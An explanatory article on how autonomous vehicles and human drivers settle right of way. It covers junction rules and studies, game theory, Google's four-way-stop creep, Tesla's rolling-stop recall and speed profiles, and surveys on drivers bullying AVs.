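# How Autonomous Vehicles and Human Drivers Negotiate the Unwritten Rules of the Road

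## How drivers settle who goes first

When two vehicles need the same piece of road at the same time, their drivers have to settle which goes first. Right of way is the priority that law gives one road user over another in such a conflict. Suppose two cars arrive together at a junction with no traffic lights or signs, from streets that cross at right angles. Section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code, in the *2024 California Code* (2024), requires the driver on the left to yield to the car on the right. New York has the same rule, as does Germany, where it is called "right before left". *eHMI for All* (2026), a virtual-reality experiment with drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, uses this rule at its simulated junction.

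Few drivers seem to think about yielding to the right. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked 50 New York drivers what decides whether they yield in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*. Forty-six named the order of arrival, 36 the other car's intended turn and 30 its speed. Only four mentioned yielding to the right, although all 50 had just driven through a dozen simulated junctions. Most believed that a car going straight has priority over one turning left, whichever side each comes from. That is not the American rule for cars that meet at right angles.

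An autonomous vehicle (AV) is driven entirely by software while the system is engaged, with no human watching the road. In mixed traffic, where AVs and human-driven vehicles share the road, an AV meets the same drivers at the same junctions as a human driver does. Engineers can program an AV to follow traffic law, but drivers' customs are harder to program because most are unwritten and some contradict the law.

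### What the written rule leaves open

Knowing the rule does not always settle who goes first. It covers cars that enter "at the same time" but does not say how many tenths of a second apart they can be. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* gives priority to the first vehicle to arrive, and to the vehicle on the right only in a tie. The statute gives priority to a vehicle that has already entered the junction, so on a literal reading a driver can gain priority by edging in. If four cars arrive at once from four directions, each has another on its right, and the rule does not determine which should go. Nor does the rule help when the driver with priority has not seen the other car, or sits and waits. The California DMV evidently expects such trouble, because it tells learners never to assume that others will give them the right of way, and to give up their own when that helps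 prevent a collision.

In other places the law leaves the decision to the driver's judgement. A Californian turning left must yield to any approaching vehicle "close enough to be dangerous", and one entering a roundabout waits for a "big enough gap". Researchers use the term "gap acceptance" for a driver's decision that a space in traffic is large enough to enter. One driver may accept a gap that another would reject, and both can be within the law.

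Drivers settle many of the remaining cases by custom. An informal road norm is a custom that drivers follow and expect others to follow, whether or not the law states or allows it. The review *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives two reasons why such norms matter: traffic rules do not always specify what a driver should do, and drivers do not strictly obey the rules that exist. The resulting norms pose quite different problems for an AV's designers.

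Taking turns at a merge is an informal norm that supplements traffic law. California requires a driver entering traffic to yield to vehicles already in the lane. In a dense queue, that could mean waiting until the queue ends, so drivers in the lane often let in one car each. Drivers are free to give up their priority, so both humans and AVs can follow this custom legally.

Many drivers slow to a walking pace at a stop sign, look both ways and carry on, and the drivers around them expect it. This norm is illegal in California, which requires a full stop before the crosswalk or limit line. An AV designed to roll through stop signs would commit this offence on every street where its owner runs it.

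Drivers can also follow a custom that contradicts the law, with little evidence that they know it does. In *Road Safety Differences Between Priority-Controlled Intersections and Right-Hand Priority Intersections*, De Ceunynck, Polders and colleagues observed two junctions in the Belgian province of Limburg for 30 hours each in 2011. One had no signs, so every driver had to yield to traffic from the right, but one of its roads carried about nine times as much traffic as the other. Drivers broke the priority rule in 54 of 201 encounters. The observers' totals imply that drivers on the busy road went first in 46 of the 115 encounters in which they should have yielded, while drivers from the quiet road did so in only 8 of 86. Drivers on both roads treated the busy one as the main road. At the other junction, where yield signs did mark a main road, drivers broke the rule in 15 of 182 encounters.

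Two junctions are thin evidence for a general rate, but De Ceunynck and colleagues cite Johannessen, who found almost the same compliance at four-armed junctions elsewhere (75%, against their 73%). They point out that the danger comes when one driver follows the written rule and the other follows the local one. An AV programmed with only the written rule would create this conflict when coming from the quiet road, because it would take priority when many drivers on the busy road did not intend to yield.

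### Speed, position and timing

Drivers rarely tell each other explicitly what they are about to do. In the 383 Belgian encounters, ten drivers used the horn, the headlights or a hand gesture. Eight of them were at the unsigned junction and already had priority, so they may well have been signalling the other car to go first.

Most of the information about who would go first came from how the cars moved. At the unsigned junction, a driver without priority was more likely to go first after holding a steady speed and less likely after stopping. That driver was especially likely to go first if the driver with priority came to a full stop. At the junction with yield signs, the odds of a violation were 4.6 times as high when the car that should have waited arrived first. De Ceunynck and colleagues interpret this partly as "first come, first served", but acknowledge that drivers who arrive first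 may instead misjudge how soon the other car will reach them.

These habits create a problem for autonomous vehicles programmed to be cautious. The software may stop a car at a junction because a sensor reading is uncertain, or because stopping seems the safe default. A driver waiting on the other road sees the stop as an invitation to go first.

In their *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, Lee and Domeyer also conclude from a decade of research that people rely mainly on movement to judge whether another road user will yield. The mix of cues varies with the manoeuvre. In one study they discuss, Felbel and colleagues had motorway drivers describe lane changes aloud. Movement made up 42% of the cues drivers mentioned, context such as the spacing between vehicles made up 45%, and explicit signals such as indicators made up 13%. Lee and Domeyer also report observations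 at junctions in Germany by Zhang and Theisen, who found that road users gave up priority more readily when they arrived later or when the other party was already near the centre of the road.

Some of these conventions could easily have been different. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (2020), simulated vehicles trained to keep traffic flowing on a one-way highway sorted themselves by speed, with the faster ones on the right. In most countries that drive on the right, the fast lane is on the left. Either arrangement works if everyone uses it, but a newcomer with the opposite habit obstructs other drivers.

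Human norms also vary from place to place. Austrian law requires drivers who give up priority to signal it, according to *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (2021), while elsewhere the gesture is optional. *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites comparisons of German and British drivers and an account of Egyptian drivers using the horn as an extra means of communication. Yang and colleagues mention the sociological idea of a "social accident", a crash in which neither party drove recklessly by their own group's standards but each misread the other. They expect a driving model fitted to New York to do less well in another driving culture. A company that moves its AVs to a new city may therefore have to learn new customs, even where the traffic code is nearly the same.

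### The game of chicken

Custom, law and movement all help drivers settle who will give way. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) begin with a driver in a traffic jam who can let in a car from a side road or push forward. They ask what the driver would do if the waiting car were self-driving and had no passengers. Game theorists model such standoffs as the game of chicken, in which each side gains by pushing on if the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. Karpus and colleagues used the payoffs below in one of their economic games. The first number in each cell is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

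| | B gives way | B pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| **A pushes** | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |

Suppose A thinks B will give way with probability *p*. If A pushes, A gets 100 when B gives way and 0 otherwise, an average of 100*p*. If A gives way, A gets 70 when B also gives way and 20 otherwise, an average of 70*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 50*p*. Pushing is better when 100*p* > 20 + 50*p*, or *p* > 0.4, so a driver who thinks there is a 50% chance the other will yield does better on average by pushing.

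The game has two stable outcomes: either A pushes and B gives way, or B pushes and A gives way. In both, neither driver can gain by changing their action alone. The payoffs do not favour one outcome over the other, so a priority rule helps the drivers settle on one. If both expect the car on the right to go first, each does best by acting accordingly. Because the rule works through shared expectation, an unofficial main road in Limburg can serve as well as a painted one, provided that both drivers know about it.

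The threshold of 0.4 depends on the payoffs, which are mild. At a junction, two drivers who both give way are left waiting for each other. If that outcome is worth 40 to each instead of 70, the threshold falls to 0.25. The 20-point gap between giving way and colliding is also far too small. If a crash counts as −1,000 instead of 0, pushing is worthwhile only when *p* is above about 0.97. When both drivers are human, fear of a crash keeps most of them from pushing on a hunch.

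An AV that always yields removes that fear. Once drivers know its policy, *p* is 1, which is above the threshold however bad a crash would be. Pushing earns 100 and giving way earns 70, so a driver who cares only about getting ahead will push every time, and the AV gets 20 from each encounter. On a busy road, the next driver then does the same.

The opposite policy, never yielding, works only if every other driver recognises the AV, knows its policy, sees it in time and is able to stop. Their best reply is then to give way, and the AV gets 100. But with a crash at −1,000, if just one driver in ten fails to yield, the AV's average payoff falls to −10, less than it would get by always giving way. Two such AVs that met would collide. The policy also conflicts with the ordinary duty to give up priority when that helps prevent a collision, a duty the California DMV teaches to every learner.

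Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, start from what roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Once people learn that a machine will stop for them, they step in front of it whenever they like, and it can't make progress. In their model, a vehicle and a pedestrian approach a crossing point in small steps, and at each step both simultaneously choose to go slow or fast. The chance of slowing rises as they get closer but never reaches certainty, so there is always a small threat that the vehicle won't yield. As soon as one slows and the other does not, the faster one goes first.

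In a test of the model, 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a small passenger vehicle that it controlled. For safety, the vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second, participants took small steps from tile to tile, and a person on board could cut the motors at any time. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the contested encounters. Their yielding followed the model closely, but the best fit treated a collision as no worse than a three-second delay. People would wait far longer than that to avoid a real collision. Soni and Fox suggest that participants were avoiding uncomfortable closeness more than injury, and that a vehicle might therefore hold its ground harmlessly by coming a little too near instead of risking a crash.

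The operator made three emergency stops in the 540 crossings. The participants involved all said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without the safety switch. Three stops are too few to generalize from, but the participants' reasoning matches what the game predicts for people who know the other side has to stop.

### What mixed traffic has to settle

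Three questions follow for AVs on real roads: whether people exploit them, whether people can read them, and which human norms they should copy.

Exploitation means taking priority or space because one expects the other vehicle to give way. The game gives drivers a motive to exploit AVs, but they may not act on it. They may not notice that a car is an AV, may doubt that it will stop, or may treat it with the courtesy they show anyone else. Measuring how often drivers exploit AVs requires observing them on the road and in experiments such as the economic games that Karpus and colleagues ran.

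An AV can confuse people even when nobody wants to exploit it. If drivers take a full stop as an offer to let them go first, the AV's designers need its movement to show what it will do next. Engineers use the term legibility for how quickly and surely an observer can infer a vehicle's intention from its movement. Some designers would add an external display, such as a lamp, screen or sign, to show other road users the AV's status or intention. Lee and Domeyer consider the need for such displays still unproven.

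Deciding whether AVs should copy an unwritten norm is easier when the norm fills a gap in the law than when it conflicts with the law. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 AV experts about a case of conflict. An AV carrying a passenger due at a meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but solid double yellow lines forbid the AV to cross into it. The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about the line. Suryana and colleagues conclude that an AV may depart from the letter of the law when strict obedience would defeat more important aims, within limits and with a justification. An AV company makes that judgement for its whole fleet, not for one driver behind one cyclist, and it would have to explain why the reasoning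 covers crossing a double yellow line but not a rolling stop.

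## Stop signs and the cars of Google and Tesla

Four-way stops, junctions with a stop sign on every approach, are common in North America, and drivers settle the order of crossing among themselves. In a 2009 test, one of Google's early self-driving cars could not get through one because it waited for the other drivers to stop completely and let it go, and they kept inching forward to gain an advantage. The New York Times reported the incident in September 2015, in an article that The Irish Times also published as *Crashes not the fault of the driverless car, says Google*.

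The Times described the test in two sentences, without giving the location, the number of cars or the waiting time, so anyone who retells the story with those details has added them. Google's test cars carried a "safety driver" who could take over, so they were forerunners of AVs rather than full AVs.

### Why waiting for everyone fails

At a four-way stop in California, cars must come to a full stop and then go in order of arrival. If two cars arrive at the same time, the one on the right goes first. A driver whose turn it is does not have to wait for every other car to stop. Google's software in effect required its cars to do so, presumably as a safeguard, since a car that is still moving may not yield.

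The condition fails in ordinary traffic. Suppose it is the Google car's turn at the southern approach, and human drivers are queuing on the other three sides.

1. The driver on the east side slows to a crawl without quite stopping, or stops and then lets the car roll half a metre. The software registers a moving car and holds.
2. The eastern driver sees a car that has the next turn and is not using it, and goes first, as drivers in Limburg tended to do.
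3. The next car in the eastern queue rolls up to the line. It arrived after the Google car and should wait for it, but it is moving, so the software holds again.
4. Meanwhile the drivers to the north and west notice that nobody is taking the turn, and they start to edge forward too.

The wait ends only when the traffic thins out, and it can be long even if nobody means to take advantage. If each of the three other drivers is completely still half the time, independently of the others, all three are still at once only an eighth of the time, and that moment must last long enough for the car to detect it and start moving. Real drivers are not independent, because one who sees another creeping is likely to creep too.

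The software had also left the decision to the other drivers, who had the least reason to help because each got across sooner by not quite stopping. In the game of chicken, they were facing a player who would always give way. Two cars running Google's software would have had no trouble, since each would have stopped and registered that the other had stopped, and the rule about the right-hand car would have settled any tie. But one driver with the usual habit of not quite stopping was enough to make this process fail.

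*Adventures in teaching self-driving cars* (Wei, 2013) quotes an account of the project in which most drivers edge into a four-way stop instead of waiting their turn.

### The creep

By 2015 Google had changed the software. Courtney Hohne, a spokeswoman for the project, told the Times that at four-way stops the car now inched forward to assert its turn while looking for signs that the other drivers were letting it go. This slow advance after stopping, called the creep, signals an intention to go next.

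The 2009 software waited for the junction to reach a certain state, whereas the later software had the car creep forward to show other drivers that it intended to take its turn, then used their response to decide whether to continue. If they held still or braked, the car continued. If one of them kept coming, it could easily stop again. At one metre per second, a little over 2 mph, a car braking at a moderate three metres per second squared needs about 17 centimetres to halt.

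Creeping also gave other drivers some reason to doubt that the car would yield, whereas a motionless car gives them none. But if the car always stops when someone challenges it, drivers who have learned this can ignore the creep and go. The Times gave no figures for how often creeping got the car its turn.

Not everyone sees a slow advance as assertive. Fortune (2015) took the repeated use of "creeping forward" in one California crash report about a Google car as a sign that the cars drove cautiously.

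Dmitri Dolgov, then a senior engineer on the project, similarly compared its cars to "a cautious student driver or a grandma" in Insurance Journal's *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As They Obey Laws* (2015). Google wanted them to drive more aggressively, as safe and law-abiding people do, so that they would fit into traffic and others would understand what they were doing and why. "Driving is a social game," he said. He also told the Times that human drivers needed to be "less idiotic".

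Donald Norman, who directed the Design Lab at the University of California, San Diego, told the Times that such cars would have to learn the right amount of aggression, which depends on the culture. John Lee, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin, pointed to eye contact, which drivers use to agree on the spot about who goes first. He asked where the eyes are in an autonomous vehicle. Creeping forward is a partial answer, since people rely mainly on a car's movement to judge whether it will yield.

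An AV also needs to know customs that it should not copy, such as braking late. During a drive with Times reporters, the Google car was nearing a red light when its laser system detected an oncoming vehicle approaching the same light too fast. The car jerked to the right in case it had to avoid a collision. The other driver was braking late, as people often do, and stopped in good time. Software that accounted for this habit would have avoided the swerve.

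Creeping forward did not break the law, because the car had already come to a full stop and moved only to take its turn. It did have to watch for pedestrians, since edging past the stop line took it into the crosswalk.

### Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla copied a different stop-sign custom. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. A Tesla running FSD is not an AV, because a human supervises the software and remains legally responsible for the driving.

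On 20 October 2020 Tesla sent a small group of early testers a version of FSD that could pass a stop sign without stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), the form on which manufacturers notify the federal regulator of a defect, lists seven conditions for this "rolling stop". The driver had to have the function switched on, and the car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph. The junction had to be an all-way stop, and every road into it had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Visibility on the approach had to be sufficient. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars near the junction, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. If any condition was not met, the car made a full stop.

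The speed cap of 5.6 mph is 2.5 metres per second, closer to a slow jog than a walk. On a literal reading, the condition about other cars covers only moving ones, so a car already waiting on another approach would not have prevented the roll. The report does not define a "relevant" car.

In October 2021 Tesla let testers choose from three driving profiles, described in *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* (Nedelea, 2022). Chill kept a larger distance from the car ahead and changed lanes less. Average kept a medium distance and, in Tesla's words, "may perform rolling stops". Assertive could also perform rolling stops, and it followed more closely, changed lanes more often and did not move out of passing lanes. Rolling stops are illegal everywhere, according to an Associated Press report cited in TechRadar's *54,000 Tesla EVs recalled as full self-driving mode ignores stop signs*, so even the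 profile Tesla called Average allowed the car to break the law.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, met Tesla about the function on 10 and 19 January 2022. On 20 January Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars. It removed the function through a software update, so owners did not have to take their cars to a workshop.

Tesla's report on the recall acknowledges that entering an all-way stop without stopping "may increase the risk of collision", and NHTSA (2022) gave a similar reason in its acknowledgement of the recall. Tesla knew of no collision, injury or death connected with the function, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022). Even so, Tesla had to describe the function as a defect relating to motor vehicle safety in its letter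 to owners, *Important Safety Recall*. The software had worked as its programmers intended, so the defect was the decision to let cars roll through all-way stops.

Incomplete stops continued after that update. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with FSD, and the notice quoted in Fortune (2023) again listed cars "not coming to a complete stop at stop signs". It also listed cars that went straight on from turn-only lanes and cars that did not respond enough to changes in the speed limit.

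### From Chill to Mad Max

Tesla's later profiles involve a more common offence, speeding. The release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* introduce two new profiles, Sloth and Mad Max. Sloth is slower than Chill, while Mad Max, named after a series of films about violent car chases, is faster than the existing Hurry profile and quicker to change lanes. According to the notes, more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds.

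Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the owner's manual, lists five profiles.

| Profile | How the car drives, according to Tesla |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Under the speed limit |
| Chill | In slower lanes, with few lane changes |
| Standard | At normal speed, matching the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with more lane changes still |

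Sloth is the only profile whose description mentions the speed limit. Along with the profile, the software uses navigation data, records from other Teslas, the speed of surrounding vehicles and the posted limit. The limit is therefore one of several influences on the car's speed, much as it is for many human drivers.

Drivers could once set their own maximum speed, but Tesla removed that setting when it introduced the new profiles, although owners still pay the speeding fines. In August 2026 Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, all but confirmed that the setting would not return and called it an "anti-pattern", a programmer's term for a bad design habit. IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, describes owners who found the Standard profile too fast and others whose cars drove below the limit in Mad Max.

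NHTSA asked Tesla about Mad Max, a driver assistance mode, within weeks of its release. Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025) reports that the agency stressed that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* relayed reports of Teslas driving at least 15 mph over the limit and of Teslas failing to stop at stop signs. These were individual sightings, so they don't show how often either happened. FSD also sped in a 2026 test in Belgium, according to Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026).

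Version 15 of Tesla's FSD software began reaching users on 22 November 2026. It still requires constant supervision, as 凤凰网's *特斯拉FSD V15首批推送* (2026) reports. Schock (2026), in *Tesla FSD v15 startet*, lists slowing down at speed cameras among the new features. Many human drivers do this too, though a car that kept to the speed limit would not need to.

NHTSA had meanwhile opened a wider inquiry into traffic violations by cars running FSD. The *ODI Resume* (2025), which the agency's defects office issued on 7 October, covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 injuries and no deaths. In the most common reports, cars entered junctions against a red light or moved into lanes of oncoming traffic, for example by crossing a double yellow line while driving straight ahead. Six of the red-light incidents ended in crashes, and several happened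 at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

Few of these violations look like customs copied from human drivers. Some of the cars seem to have stopped fully at a red light and then driven on while it was still red, which other drivers don't expect. Software errors are a more likely explanation, so the inquiry is weak evidence about the dangers of imitating people. It bears more directly on supervision, because NHTSA wants to know whether FSD acts so unexpectedly that even an attentive driver has no time to intervene. Tesla tells drivers in its manual never to assume that the car will stop or continue at a junction, and leaves them to decide which it should do.

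NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports by 3 December 2025, when it sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Tesla asked for more time. In January 2026 it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day, according to a schedule published by NHTSA (2026). In March NHTSA extended the deadline for part of the answer to 13 April, according to a later notice (NHTSA, 2026).

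NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (9 October 2026) describes another complaint, a petition alleging that the roughly 1,000 Robotaxis Tesla itself operates exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three video links, and NHTSA has opened a review to decide whether to grant the petition. Robotaxis use an automated driving system rather than driver assistance, and where no human supervises such a system, NHTSA cannot answer that the person behind the wheel is responsible.

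### Should a machine break a rule that most people break?

Google and Tesla both copied human habits at stop signs, but Google chose the creep, which is legal, while Tesla chose the rolling stop, which is not. A creep is useful only when other drivers are present, because it is a signal to them. Tesla's rolling stop required that no relevant car be moving nearby, so it could do little to help drivers settle who went first. It mainly made the ride quicker and smoother.

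Rolling through a stop sign saved little time. A car that brakes gently from 5.6 mph to a standstill and then speeds up again, at two metres per second squared each way, takes about 1.3 seconds longer than one that rolls through, plus any time it spends stopped. The experts whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed about the cyclist and the double yellow line were willing to bend the law when strict obedience would defeat a more important aim, but saving a second or two at an empty junction is hardly such an aim.

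Supporters of the rolling stop can reply that nothing is lost either, because a human driver stops to have time to look both ways, whereas a Tesla's cameras cover every direction at once. Not Tesla App's *Tesla FSD Beta*, an article on a fan site, goes through the seven conditions and suggests that the software may have rolled through stop signs much more safely than people do. This is plausible, since few people check seven conditions before rolling through. The lack of known crashes is only weak support for this view. The function was in use for 15 months, at first among a small group of testers, and was used only at junctions that seemed empty, with a human watching each time. Tesla's report does not give the number of rolling stops, so their crash rate cannot be compared with that of human drivers.

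A better argument for copying an unlawful custom is that other people expect it. The driver behind may expect the car in front to roll through and may hit it when it stops completely. Early AVs were hit from behind quite often, and the Belgian junctions posed a similar danger. But none of Tesla's conditions required a car to be following, so Tesla evidently wasn't trying to prevent such crashes. The argument applies better to speeding, because on a motorway where everyone drives 10 mph over the limit, a car that obeys the limit forces a stream of others to change lanes around it.

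The main safety objection is that Tesla's conditions depended on what the software detected. If it missed a pedestrian, the car would treat the junction as empty and roll on. An unconditional stop gives some protection here, because the cameras and the supervising driver have longer to notice the pedestrian, who also sees a stationary car. A human who rolls through a stop sign can overlook someone too, but that lapse is not repeated in thousands of other cars. A risk that is negligible for one car can therefore matter across a fleet. Suppose that each of the 53,822 recalled cars had rolled through ten junctions a day, and that the software had missed a person in the way at one junction in a million. It would have missed roughly one person every two days. Both rates are invented, and a careful driver would have caught many of the misses.

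Drivers have worked out among themselves that rolling through a stop sign is acceptable and that 10 mph over the limit is normal. Pedestrians and cyclists had little say in these customs, though a collision is more likely to injure them. The allegation about school zones is therefore more serious than the complaints about motorway speeds. A school-zone limit exists to protect children on foot, and a speeding car endangers them even if other cars are speeding too.

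A person who rolls through a stop sign chooses to do so and risks the fine. With FSD, Tesla decides how each profile behaves, but the owner who chose the profile gets the ticket. NHTSA treated Tesla's decision to program the rolling stop as a defect. With the speed profiles, it has so far asked questions and pointed to the driver's responsibility. The reason may be that the rolling stop was a more visible decision, since Tesla had written it down as a list of conditions that a regulator could read. Version 15 relies on an end-to-end network, which learns from examples to turn camera images into driving commands and can pick up a human habit that no engineer wrote down.

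Requiring a full stop at an empty junction may still not be sensible. If it isn't, the road authority can replace the stop signs with yield signs where visibility is good. Rolling through would then be legal for everyone, and a body that is also accountable to pedestrians would be making the decision.

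## What drivers say they would do, and what they do in simulators

The drivers who kept Google's car waiting at a four-way stop in 2009 may not have known that software was driving it. To exploit an AV on purpose, a driver has to recognise it and expect it to give way. In 2016 the press began to warn that people would do this. Reporting on research by the London School of Economics and the tyre maker Goodyear, Business Insider wrote that some drivers intended to "bully" AVs, and GeekWire wrote that aggressive drivers would probably take advantage of them.

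Tennant, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed 11,827 drivers in 11 European countries, mostly on their attitudes to AVs. At first, 29% said they would be comfortable driving alongside one and 41% said they would be uncomfortable. After about 20 minutes of questions, the figures were 34% and 32%. They also scored each driver's openness to AVs and placed each on a scale from "co-operative" to "combative", which included an item about forcing one's way in where two queues merge. A quarter of drivers said they did this at least sometimes, and 64% of those drivers were in the half of the sample that was more open to AVs.

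Tennant and colleagues suggest that combative drivers may see AVs as easier to deal with than people. But the correlation could arise without anyone planning to exploit an AV, because co-operative drivers enjoy negotiating with other people and may be unenthusiastic about AVs for that reason.

The talk of bullying came from six focus groups of eight people each. One British participant expected AVs to stop, so that "you're just going to nip round". Others imagined human drivers becoming more considerate around AVs that drove courteously. Six focus groups can show that some people think of bullying AVs, but not how many would do it.

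### Asking about bullying directly

Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, surveyed 998 drivers, 495 in China and 503 in South Korea. They wrote eleven scenarios in which a driver could behave badly towards another vehicle. Some participants read that a human was driving the other vehicle, and the rest read that it was an AV. In one scenario, which Liu (2022) describes in the lecture *Social interactions between human and machine drivers*, participants imagine being in the middle of three lanes behind a slower car. They rate how likely they are to overtake it on the right, from 1 (very low) to 10 (very high).

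Participants who read about AVs reported a greater intention to bully than those who read about human drivers. Chinese drivers, men and younger people gave more aggressive answers than Koreans, women and older people. Participants' attitudes to AVs explained less than 1% of the variation in their intention to bully them (a correlation of −0.087). Paschalidis and Chen (2022), in *Moral disengagement mechanisms in interactions of human drivers with autonomous vehicles*, point out that the bullying scores were low overall. Most participants therefore did not say they would bully other vehicles.

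The example also differs from the standoffs at junctions and merges because overtaking on the right, though it may be rude, does not depend on the slow car giving way. Someone may be more willing to pass an AV just because they expect it to stay slow.

Liu describes a later study with Li that used more polite scenarios and found no such difference. For instance, Li and Liu asked how likely drivers were to avoid following the car ahead too closely and, in a second experiment, to keep close behind it. People gave similar answers for AVs and ordinary cars. One of Liu's explanations is that drivers are harsher on AVs only when the AVs drive badly. This would fit the overtaking example, in which the car ahead is annoyingly slow.

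*Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (He, Xia and Dai, 2025) surveyed 194 drivers in Wuhan, a Chinese city where driverless taxis operate, and got the opposite result from the 2020 survey. The drivers rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to do things such as rush a left turn or change lanes at a bottleneck. In four of the five scenarios that compared AVs with human-driven cars, drivers scored as slightly less aggressive towards AVs. The largest difference was 3.46 for AVs against 3.65 for human-driven cars.

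He and colleagues' scoring method makes their result hard to interpret. The aggressiveness score averages only the answers from 3 to 5, so it leaves out everyone who thought the manoeuvre unlikely. If ten drivers answer 5 about a human-driven car and everyone else answers 1, the score is 5. If the same ten answer 5 about an AV and another ten answer 3, the score falls to 4, although twice as many drivers are willing to attempt the manoeuvre. The reported significance test (t = 3.37, p = 0.043) also matches a comparison of four pairs of averages rather than of 194 drivers' answers.

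### Does aggression against an AV seem less wrong?

Liu, Zhai and Li (2022), in *Is it OK to bully automated cars?*, showed 956 people the same video, filmed from a car while the vehicle in front kept braking suddenly. They told some participants that the car behind was an AV and others that a human was driving it. Participants rated how acceptable, risky and immoral the braking was, and how much anger and disgust it caused.

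The researchers also varied the wording of the questions, asking some participants to rate "the aggressive behaviour" and others to rate the behaviour towards the AV or towards the human driver. With the neutral wording, the victim's identity made no difference. When the questions named the victim, participants judged the behaviour towards the AV as more acceptable, less risky and less immoral than the behaviour towards the human driver, and reported less anger and disgust.

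The researchers had told everyone who the victim was, so the neutral wording did not conceal it. That wording probably drew attention to the driver in front, whose braking was equally dangerous whoever the victim was. People seem to have discounted the harm only when the question made them think of the victim as a machine. Some may also have taken the repeated mention of an AV as a hint that it was supposed to matter. Liu and colleagues infer that AVs might do better to look like ordinary cars, but only observation on the road can test this.

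An AV that seemed to have feelings might receive more consideration. In *Humanization or Intellectualization?*, Yu, Qu and Ge (2026) described two robot drivers to 347 Chinese motorists. "ZX-21" had a good memory, self-control and moral judgement, and "Q" could feel pride, fear, pain and hunger. Participants then imagined each robot driving badly, for example by constantly braking and accelerating in front of them.

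They reported less dangerous driving around Q than around ZX-21, with average risky driving scores of 2.41 and 2.88 on a scale from 1 to 5. They also showed less moral disengagement, which is psychologists' term for making excuses for breaking one's own standards. For example, a driver might reason that cutting in front of an AV does no harm because it has extra safety features. Moral disengagement averaged 2.12 for Q and 2.52 for ZX-21 on a scale from 1 to 6.

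Yu and colleagues did not include a human driver, so it is unclear whether Q received as much consideration as a person would. No carmaker could honestly advertise a car that feels pain or hunger. Because the robots in these scenarios had provoked the participants, their answers reflect retaliation more than exploitation. Economic games, in which a selfish choice leaves the other player with less, better test whether guilt keeps people from acting selfishly.

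### When the AV asks to go first

Chinese law, like California's, requires a driver at a junction without signals to yield to a car from the right. In *Analysis of bullying behavior by human-driven vehicles toward automated vehicles*, Wang, Xiao and Liang (2026) asked 407 drivers in Changsha to imagine approaching such a junction at 40 km/h with an AV coming from the right. The researchers counted it as bullying if the driver chose to go first. In one version, the AV sent the driver a message requesting to go first through vehicle-to-vehicle communication, a direct data link between cars. In the other, the driver knew only that the car was an AV.

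The request reduced drivers' stated intention to go first. It was the second-strongest influence in the researchers' statistical model, with a standardised coefficient of −0.253, where zero would mean no effect. The strongest, at 0.660, was subjective norms, meaning a driver's sense of what other people approve of. Wang and colleagues conclude that social norms drive bullying more than emotion does.

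The questions they used weaken that conclusion. They measured norms by asking whether drivers would go first if a passenger told them to, and whether they would do so even if a passenger objected. They measured intention by asking whether drivers would go first, and whether they would if they were in a hurry. Anyone inclined to go first would tend to answer yes to all four, so a strong link between "norms" and intention is to be expected. Answering yes to the question about a passenger's objections was also treated as a sign of being influenced by other people, although it meant defying them.

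Participants did not answer the same questions about a human-driven car, so the survey cannot show that drivers treat AVs worse than human-driven cars. Drivers in Limburg often broke the same rule with one another, and many people in Changsha may have been describing how they treat any car. The AV's request may have reduced their intention to go first just by reminding them of the rule, in which case a human driver's request could work equally well.

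Wang and colleagues also report that the request worked especially well on older drivers, but their figures suggest the opposite. The coefficient was −0.250 for people over 40 and −0.358 for those aged 18 to 30. Only about 20 participants were over 40, so neither conclusion is reliable.

### Behind a simulated wheel

In a simulator, people have to act rather than predict what they would do, and researchers can make AVs and human-driven cars move identically. *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017) describes a trial with 60 drivers by TRL, a British transport research company. The drivers had to cross a junction through a line of cars moving at 20 mph, with gaps that grew from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds. The AVs had sensors on their roofs, and an information sheet explained how AVs behave.

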